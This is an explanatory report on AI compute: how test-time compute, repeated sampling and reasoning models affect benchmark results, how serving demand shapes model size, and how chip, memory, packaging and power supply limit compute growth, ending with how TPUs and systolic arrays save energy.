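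## Spending more compute on each answer

A company can use its serving capacity to answer more questions or to answer each one better. Test-time compute is the compute a model uses to answer a single question. At 2 operations per parameter per token, writing 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer takes about a hundred times as much arithmetic as writing the answer alone.

One way to use test-time compute is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps and each new token can build on them. In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and a program picks one of the answers. In search, a program scores several possible next steps for a partial answer, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. Agents can combine all three methods over hours of work, while also running code and reacting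 to the results.

### Many attempts, one answer

If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. But the user wants one answer, so a person or a program has to pick a correct one from the attempts.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had a DeepSeek model attempt real software repairs, which unit tests (small programs that check the code's behaviour) can judge. The share of problems solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. They also gave competition mathematics problems to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of them in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. Without an answer key, the researchers had to choose an answer by majority vote or with a model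 trained to score answers. Even with the method that improved more, accuracy rose only from 40.5% with 100 attempts to 41.4% with 10,000.

A vote converges on the model's most common answer, so more attempts don't help if that answer is wrong. Fallible checkers have a similar limit. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and a checker accepts all of these and 2% of the wrong ones. Then only about a third of the accepted answers are right, whether the model makes a thousand attempts or a million. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore recommends remeasuring a checker's error rate whenever the model that produces the answers changes.

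Even perfect checking can't help much on problems a model almost never solves. If the model's chance of success were 15.9% per attempt on every software problem, it would have solved virtually all of them in 250 attempts. It solved 56%, so its chance must have been close to zero on many of the problems.

### From board games to reasoning models

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) made an early measurement of how much test-time compute can replace a given amount of training compute. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The networks used AlphaZero, a method that learns from self-play and searches possible continuations before each move. Jones varied this search from 1 to 512 positions. On a 9-by-9 board, a network with ten times as much training compute could play equally well with about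 one-fifteenth of the search. Jones was surprised that training and search could replace each other so easily, and suggested that search is efficient because it has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position.

Hex has exact rules and a clear winner, so this rate need not hold for language models. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues ran a comparable test with Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 competition mathematics questions. They trained one version of the model to revise its own answers and another to score each step of a solution. They sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts.

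The best method depended on the difficulty of the question. Easy questions gained most from revising one answer repeatedly, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Step-by-step search helped on fairly hard questions. On easy ones, more search lowered accuracy, probably because it found answers that the scorer mistakenly rated highly. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the accuracy of plain repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, although this excludes the considerable compute needed to estimate the difficulty.

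Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total compute. Making a model M times larger, with the same training data, multiplies the compute for both training and serving by M. If the small model gets that whole budget, it can use

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times as many tokens per question. R is the number of tokens the larger model will generate in use, divided by the number in its training data, and the 3 comes from the 6 operations per parameter in training against 2 in use. With M = 14, the three values of R in the study give:

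| Tokens generated per training token (R) | Tokens the small model can use per question, relative to the large one |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

With light use, the small model usually did better on easy and medium questions. The larger model was generally better on hard questions or under heavy use. None of the test-time methods made much progress on the hardest level of questions.

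In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first of what are now called reasoning models. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics exam, rising steadily with each doubling of test-time compute. With one attempt per problem, o1 scored 74.4%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised that to 83.3%, and using a scoring model to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. For GPT-4o, which had no such training, taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

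A version of o1 with extra training in programming was tested on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with the contest's grading used to check its submissions. It scored 213 points with the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem. When allowed 10,000 per problem, it scored 362, which was above the gold-medal threshold.

### Where the returns flatten

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent measurements. The team, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with far more tokens than most evaluations allow. The last column below converts the average gains to a common scale, on the assumption that each doubling of the token budget adds the same gain.

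| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
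| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small, but it came from a small increase in budget, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. Scores on HealthBench, by contrast, were flat. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

All these scores are also somewhat inflated, because they count a model's best submission even if it later replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In half of the runs, the test software reported whether each submission was correct. This feedback nearly doubled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 to 15.5 points, so a user without an answer key should expect a smaller gain.

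Newer models generally made better use of a single long run. When the researchers split the same budget among ten separate attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models did worse than with one long run. Separate attempts can still save time, since a chip can process them together. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that separate attempts reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster than longer reasoning, although they used more tokens.

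Extra reasoning can also make results worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models of 32 billion parameters on 60 AIME problems. Their accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar peaks for agents that take more turns. The growing record of earlier steps interfered with the agents' reasoning, and they failed some tasks they had solved with smaller budgets.

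### The acceleration since reasoning models

Test-time compute may not be the only reason that Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen faster since o1 (14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning). Reasoning models are also trained differently, and the AIME results suggest that the training and the extra compute work together, since 64 times the compute did little for GPT-4o, which hadn't been trained to use it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that reinforcement learning makes it possible to solve some tasks that no amount of test-time compute could have solved before. Developers may also have put their best data and methods into their reasoning models.

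The timing is also unclear. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the index almost doubled, but dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1. A date estimated from so few leading models could easily be off by months, so this doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. A cleaner test would be to run each model at several compute budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues did, and separately track how scores at a fixed budget change between generations.

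### Sizing a model for heavy use

If a model with N parameters trains on D tokens and then processes T tokens in use, its lifetime compute is

6ND + 2NT.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the N and D that minimise this total for a given loss. Adding the serving term to the earlier condition for the best split between size and data gives

α × A/N^α = (1 + T/(3D)) × β × B/D^β.

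With T = 0, this is the training-only rule. As T grows, the best design accepts a larger penalty for small size and makes up for it with more data. With the refitted scaling law, the cheapest ways to match Chinchilla's loss are:

| Tokens served | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Serving FLOP | Saving over the 73-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0 | |
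| 10 trillion | 34 billion | 3.7 trillion | 7.8 × 10^23 | 6.9 × 10^23 | 28% |
| 100 trillion | 21 billion | 13 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 61% |

In the middle row, training takes about a third more compute than it would with the larger model, but serving takes less than half as much.

The last row probably goes too far. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that loss kept falling even at 10,000 tokens per parameter, but that scaling laws fitted to ordinary training runs overestimated how much the extra data would help. The case for small models is stronger in money than in FLOP, because chips often achieve much lower utilisation when generating text than in training. Sardana and colleagues assumed 1% utilisation for generating text and 50% for training. On that assumption, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model serving 2 trillion tokens costs 36% more than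 the cheapest model of equal quality, but needs only 1.3% more FLOP over its lifetime than the equal-quality model that uses the least compute.

Longer reasoning and repeated attempts raise T, which strengthens the case for small models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimises model size, data and the number of attempts together, and also favours smaller models trained for longer.

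A developer could instead cut training compute, accept a weaker model and make up for it with more test-time compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that saving a factor of 10 in training costs a factor of about 25 in inference. If training would have taken X and inference Y, the swap saves compute only when

X/10 + 25Y < X + Y,

or when Y is less than about 4% of X. That rules it out for popular models. It could make sense for a model that will answer only a few valuable questions, but MIRI also finds that larger models gain more from each token on harder, longer tasks, so the exchange is likely to be worse on exactly those questions.

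### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a method for signing digital messages, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much faster attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a group of agents that read the published research, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second made it work by using a previously unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice, the regular grid of points in many dimensions on which its security depends. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38,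 a factor of 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security.

According to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack extends well-known tools without fundamentally new mathematics, and its code breaks a weakened challenge version in a few hours, which made the result easy to check. The same model spent about a week, a billion output tokens and another $100,000 or so on a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Nobody can run that attack in practice, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

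These cases show what $100,000 can buy, but not how results change with the budget. The amount of compute also wasn't the only factor. The first AES runs ended with the model responding that the problem was too hard, and progress began after a researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems.

### Forecasting abilities that have a price

If results depend on spending, a forecast of when AI will be able to do something should state a budget. AI could find flaws like HAWK's for $100,000 in 2026, but it will be able to do so for $100 only later. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If that rate applied to research problems, the price would fall to about $7,700 after one year and $600 after two. Epoch AI uses such price falls to argue that high inference costs may be temporary for any given ability.

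Trends in test scores are also harder to interpret. Scores measured at a fixed budget can understate the progress of newer models, which often gain more from long runs. If the budget rises over time, the scores reflect both better models and larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets. METR (2026) considers a plain score sufficient only where a larger budget would hardly change it.

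Higher spending doesn't always mean that progress comes from spending more, though. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a longer task naturally takes more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours. If AI completes longer tasks at the same fraction of the human cost, its ability has grown. Paying more for the same task, by contrast, stops making economic sense once the AI costs as much as a person. An AI that now costs 1% as much as a person has room for two tenfold increases in spending. At FrontierMath's rate of 11.7 points per tenfold increase, those would add about 23 points, and a forecaster who extended that rise into later years would expect too much.

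## What limits the supply of compute

Training, research and serving all use the same stock of AI chips. Any one of them can grow faster than the stock for a while by taking a larger share, but not indefinitely.

### Where the fivefold growth comes from

Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of past growth to more chips, 33% to longer training runs and 27% to better chips. If these are shares on a logarithmic scale, fivefold growth means that each year's runs use 1.9 times as many chips as the previous year's, the chips are 1.5 times as fast, and the runs last 1.7 times as long.

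Longer training runs probably account for less than one-third of the growth in training compute in recent years. Epoch AI estimates, from 38 frontier models released since 2020, that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), which accounts for only about a fifth of fivefold annual growth in training compute. The one-third share covers a longer period, beginning in 2018.

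According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). Developers rarely publish such figures, so there may have been larger runs. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days at 40% utilisation.

### Why very long runs don't pay

A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start training early, which allows more time, or start late, with better chips and methods. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year, and that a run keeps the chips and methods it started with. A run of L years that ends on the chosen date then delivers effective compute proportional to

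L × e^(−gL).

A run delivers the most effective compute for a given budget when its length L is 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware performance per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A run twice as long would deliver 26% less effective compute for the same money because it would start with much older technology.

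On the current trend, frontier runs will reach this limit in May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The date depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as newer estimates suggest, the best length is 5.7 months, and runs on the trend line would have exceeded that length in early 2026. But a developer that can adopt new methods or add new chips partway through a run loses less by starting early.

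Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute grows about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. One data centre the size of Colossus 2 could perform over 10^28 FLOP in 8.6 months, so much larger runs are still possible. But a run that size would occupy the whole site for that time, leaving no capacity there for research or serving customers.

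### From lithography machines to finished chips

Factories make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. They coat a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a circuit pattern onto it through a mask, etch away the unprotected material and repeat the process for many layers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines required for the finest patterns.

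ASML now expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028, as Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*. Computing power can still grow by more than 30% a year, because ASML's machines stay in use for years, so the number in operation keeps rising, and newer chip designs get more computation from each wafer.

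Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. In October 2026 its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, since customers were raising their orders while TSMC was expanding, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, a Chinese news report. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, and has nearly 20 factories under construction. But a newly announced extra factory for its 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced, should not start mass production until the first half of 2028, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*.

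TSMC also has reason to be careful about building new factories. Lennart Heim, a cofounder of Epoch AI, explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that a chip factory without enough customers can ruin its owner. He says TSMC needs to use at least 80% of a factory's capacity, so it can't simply build for an AI company that asks for a hundred times more chips.

The processor then needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is usually the most expensive component of an AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most HBM, which consists of stacked memory chips connected by vertical wires through the silicon. Finally, a process called advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they sit side by side on a layer of fine wiring that carries data between them much faster than an ordinary circuit board.

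Packaging is also scarce. Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and it was still in short supply in September (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests that TSMC may soon charge more for CoWoS.

### Why memory is probably the tightest constraint

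An AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three determines how many chips the industry can finish. Epoch AI reports that all three have been in tight supply since 2023. In a separate overview, it called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) perhaps the most binding constraint as of late 2025.

Financial results from late 2026 suggest that memory still limits the supply of compute. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix had record revenue of 104.6 trillion won ($78 billion) in the third quarter, up 32% from the previous quarter, and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won. Its operating margin was 80%, compared with 59% at TSMC. Memory factories can't expand by a third in three months, so much of the increase in revenue probably came from higher prices, which buyers paid because they had few alternatives.

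Ganglani also reports that SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 and has long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Schoon (2026), in *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030*, goes further, reporting that the company is sold out through 2029. Its chief executive expects the shortage to be worst in 2027, according to Roach (2026), in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*. These forecasts come from a seller that benefits if customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts. The profits are stronger evidence, but they cover all of SK Hynix's memory, including chips for phones and PCs, and TSMC may be charging less than the market would bear.

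Packaging capacity may also be quicker to add than memory capacity. Equipment for it takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and market rumours put TSMC's CoWoS output at 200,000 wafers a month or more in 2027, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. Memory makers are short of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where they make chips, and only a few companies can build those. SK Hynix is raising its investment from about 30 trillion won in 2025 to at least 40 trillion in 2026. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) warns of possible overcapacity later, which gives memory makers a reason not to expand too fast.

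### Electricity and buildings

The supply of compute also depends on electrical power. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and by late 2025 AI data centres had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, but computation per dollar grows at a similar rate, so Epoch AI finds that the power needed per dollar spent on chips has stayed roughly flat. If annual spending on chips rises by 70%, the power needed to run the newly bought chips also rises by about 70%.

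Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of power by 2028. Data centres that can't get enough from the grid can install gas turbines, but turbine makers had seen a decade of flat demand and, Heim says, were unprepared for such orders. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most large sites that will open before the end of 2028 should already be under construction. One of them is Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about two and a half times that of Colossus 2 today.

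It is less clear that power or construction limits the industry as a whole. At CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, the time from delivery to first revenue fell from about three months in May 2025 to a matter of weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI. If chips had been piling up in warehouses for lack of sites, that time would have risen. CoreWeave is only one company, though, and conditions may have changed since. Ganglani reports that by October 2026 investors were worried about continued bottlenecks in data centre construction.

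### The leading developers are outgrowing the supply

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. OpenAI's compute has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates from the company's power capacity figures that it grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic's compute has probably grown faster still.

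This was possible because the leading developers started with a small share. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest ran other companies' models, recommendation systems for advertising and social media, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

If a developer has 12% of the world's stock of compute, and its own stock grows fourfold a year while the world's triples, its share rises by a third each year and passes half after five years. The world's stock tripled in 2025, but it won't keep tripling if sales grow only 2.5-fold a year, since the stock is the total of past sales minus old chips, which are too few to matter much. The last column of the table is calculated from the tripling in 2025, with annual sales growing 2.5-fold a year after that.

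| End of year | Developer's share if the stock triples each year | Developer's share if sales grow 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12% | 12% |
| 2026 | 16% | 18% |
| 2027 | 21% | 28% |
| 2028 | 28% | 45% |
| 2029 | 38% | 71% |
| 2030 | 51% | over 100% |

The last entry is impossible, so in that case the developer's growth would have to slow before 2030. Two developers growing at this rate would reach the limit sooner. OpenAI's plans imply a slight slowdown. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power would grow 2.5-fold a year. With chips becoming 40% more efficient each year, its compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year.

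The growth of frontier training compute could therefore slow in two steps. Fourfold growth in a developer's chips and 1.4-fold growth in run length are together enough for fivefold growth in training compute. When runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only as fast as the developer's chip supply, unless the developer diverts compute from research and customers. When the developer can no longer increase its share of the world's chips, its supply can grow only as fast as the world's total.

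The world's compute could grow faster if companies spent more, but they already spend a lot. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Investment in AI chips and data centres across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so for the world's compute to grow fourfold a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. Otherwise the developers' compute would keep growing, but more slowly.

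### Demand and the rationing of 2026

Demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold in a year, and the research firm Exponential View estimates that the world total has grown at about the same rate. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that capacity for a fixed model and prompt length grows 3.4-fold a year. At these rates, the ratio of demand to capacity rises 2.9-fold each year, and even a fivefold surplus of capacity would be gone in 18 months.

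The two rates aren't quite comparable, because a count of tokens combines small models with large ones, and text that models read with text they write, which costs several times as much. If most of the growth in tokens came from search summaries written by small models, it needed far less than ten times the compute, but each token may have needed more compute than before if the growth came mostly from long sessions with coding agents. The 3.4-fold figure may also be too low, since Epoch AI's later index shows 4.6-fold growth for agents' work.

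Epoch AI also estimated possible demand from programmers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Apple reportedly allowed some engineers up to $300 of tokens a day. If every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as these employees, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Nvidia's latest chips could supply that for short prompts, but they could not supply the upper end for the long prompts that agents use. The estimate is rough, with a twentyfold range, and employees at two rich technology companies are not typical.

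The companies' behaviour is better evidence of a shortage. In late March 2026, according to Scientific American, heavy users of Claude began reaching their five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes. Anthropic made sessions count more heavily against these limits at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. It had also lowered a default setting that controls the model's thinking. OpenAI began shutting down Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week reached four million. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30%. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2.

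Flat-rate subscriptions made rationing more likely. A subscriber who uses a model ten times as much as another costs the company about ten times as much but pays the same. The limits also reflected how companies chose to divide their compute. Heim mentions reports that around 60% of AI companies' compute goes to research and development, and they could have used some of that compute to serve customers instead.

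### Whether efficiency and prices will close the gap

AI needs less compute each year to do the same work, which is the main reason to doubt that a shortage will last. Even after adjusting for cheaper hardware, the cost of achieving a given benchmark score has been falling nearly ninefold a year. Thinner profit margins may explain part of this, but even half that rate would exceed the 2.9-fold yearly gap between demand and capacity. If people wanted only what AI could do a year earlier, there would soon be a surplus of chips.

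But lower costs also create new uses, and many users switch to better models as soon as they appear. The 30% rise in rental prices suggests that, at least in early 2026, these effects outweighed the gains in efficiency. Epoch AI expects everyday users to get smaller, cheaper models that quickly match the previous frontier, while the largest models are used for work that justifies a high price, such as programming.

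Higher prices would remove the need for rationing. The tenfold growth in tokens happened while many developers were cutting prices, so it is weak evidence of what demand would be if prices rose. Heim expects companies to charge more eventually, although in the spring they preferred usage limits, which let everyone keep some access. Higher prices can't add chips right away, but they discourage less valuable uses and help pay for new factories.

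A fall in investment could also end the shortage. In October 2026, SK Hynix's shares were down by about half from their mid-year peak despite record profits, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. South Korea's central bank warned that the country's exports could be up to $100 billion below forecast if large American technology companies cut back.

### How export controls divide the supply

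Export controls limit China's access to this supply. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 and extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, then partly loosened them later that year. The US and several allies also restrict exports of lithography machines, HBM and processor dies (the bare silicon), all of which Chinese companies struggle to produce.

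Huawei makes its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain. They accounted for about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling had added the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China's supply by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly two million. Chip designers worldwide had sold ten times that total by then.

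## How AI-specific chips gain their advantage

Factories can make a limited number of chips a year, so the growth of compute also depends on how much work each chip can do. AI accelerators do more work than general processors using the same power because their designers gave up flexibility. A general processor, or CPU, can run any program, but it spends much of its area and energy on managing instructions and fetching data. At the other extreme, Bitcoin mining chips compute one fixed function and can do nothing else. A chip with one language model's weights built into its circuits would be similarly narrow, and its owner would have to replace it to run a new model. AI accelerators lie between these extremes because they specialise in matrix multiplication, which lets them run nearly any neural network but makes them poorly suited to programs such as web browsers.

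### The energy cost of moving data

Until about 2004, smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages, so engineers could pack more of them into the same area without using more power. When voltages stopped falling, heat limited how much power a chip could use. *ISSCC Keynote* (Lipsky, 2014) reports a talk in which Stanford professor Mark Horowitz put this limit at around 100 watts for desktop and server processors and called for specialised chips and better algorithms. Once a chip reaches its power limit, it can go faster only if each operation takes less energy.

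Most of that energy goes on moving numbers, not on calculating with them. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, cites Horowitz's figure of 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for adding two 8-bit numbers on a 45-nanometre chip. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) gives these figures for 16-bit numbers on the same generation of chips:

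| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Compared with a multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.18 | 0.3 times |
| Multiplication | 0.62 | 1 |
| Access to a small on-chip memory | 8 | 13 times |
| Access to a larger on-chip memory | 11 | 18 times |
| Access to DRAM | 640 | 1,030 times |

DRAM is the main memory outside the processor, and HBM is a stacked form of it. Suppose a chip fetches a weight and an input from DRAM, multiplies them and adds the product to a running total. The fetches take 1,280 picojoules and the arithmetic takes 0.8, so at 100 watts the chip can do this 78 billion times a second. If it uses each fetched number 256 times, the fetches take only 5 picojoules per multiplication, and the chip can do 17 trillion multiplications a second at the same power. A real chip would gain less, since it also uses energy to move numbers internally.

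Newer chips use less energy for both arithmetic and memory access, but the imbalance remains. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and 5 picojoules for each bit read from DRAM. Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM therefore takes 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as the arithmetic.

### Multiplying matrices in a systolic array

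Google's solution was a systolic array, a design from the 1970s that most computer architects had forgotten. It is a grid of simple cells. At each step, a cell multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running total and passes its numbers to its neighbours.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs might have weights of 5 and 6 for the first input, and 7 and 8 for the second. If it processes two tokens, with inputs (1, 2) and (3, 4), the first token's outputs are 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 and 1×6 + 2×8 = 22, and the second token's are 43 and 50.

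Each of the four cells holds one weight throughout. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right at each step, while running totals move down. Each token's second input enters the lower row one step after its first input enters the upper row, so that it arrives at the same time as that token's running total.

| Step | Upper left (weight 5) | Upper right (weight 6) | Lower left (weight 7) | Lower right (weight 8) |
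|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | |
| 3 | | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = **43** | 6 + 2×8 = **22** |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4×8 = **50** |

The finished outputs, in bold, leave the grid from the bottom. The array has read eight numbers from memory, four weights and four inputs, and used each twice. A processor that fetched both numbers for each of the eight multiplications would have made sixteen reads.

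The saving grows with the size of the grid. In a 256-by-256 grid, each input takes part in 256 multiplications, and each weight stays in place while the grid processes hundreds or thousands of tokens. Running totals don't return to memory until they are complete. The cells need hardly any control logic, because each does the same thing at every step. According to Jouppi, Google's array uses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of each calculation more than tenfold.

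Half of the table's cells are empty because the grid takes time to fill and drain. A grid n cells wide needs B + 2n − 2 steps to process B tokens, so a 256-wide grid would be 80% busy with 2,048 tokens. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the Google DeepMind guide, explains that this delay occurs only at the start, since new weights and inputs can follow the old ones without a gap.

### Google's first TPU

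In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition networks on CPUs. Its engineers responded with the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which they designed, built and deployed in 15 months. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe a chip that ran finished models but could not train them. It had 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells, each performing one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, at 700 million cycles a second:

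65,536 × 2 × (700 × 10^6) ≈ 92 trillion operations per second.

The cells worked on 8-bit whole numbers. Multiplying these can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers. Control logic occupied only 2% of the chip.

Google tested the TPU on six programs representing 95% of the neural-network work in its data centres. On average, weighted by use, one TPU was 29 times as fast as an Intel Haswell CPU and 15 times as fast as one of the two processors on an Nvidia K80 card. Depending on the program, it was between 1.2 and 71 times as fast as the CPU. Per watt, a TPU server did 17 to 34 times as much work as a CPU server and 14 to 16 times as much as a GPU server. The better-known figure of 30 to 80 times per watt excludes the power used by the host CPU that each accelerator needs.

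Google measured its own chip, the TPU, on its own programs, and the task suited the TPU. One program had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. The GPU could meet that limit only with small batches, at 37% of its highest throughput, while the TPU reached 80% of its own. An offline task with no time limit would have narrowed the gap.

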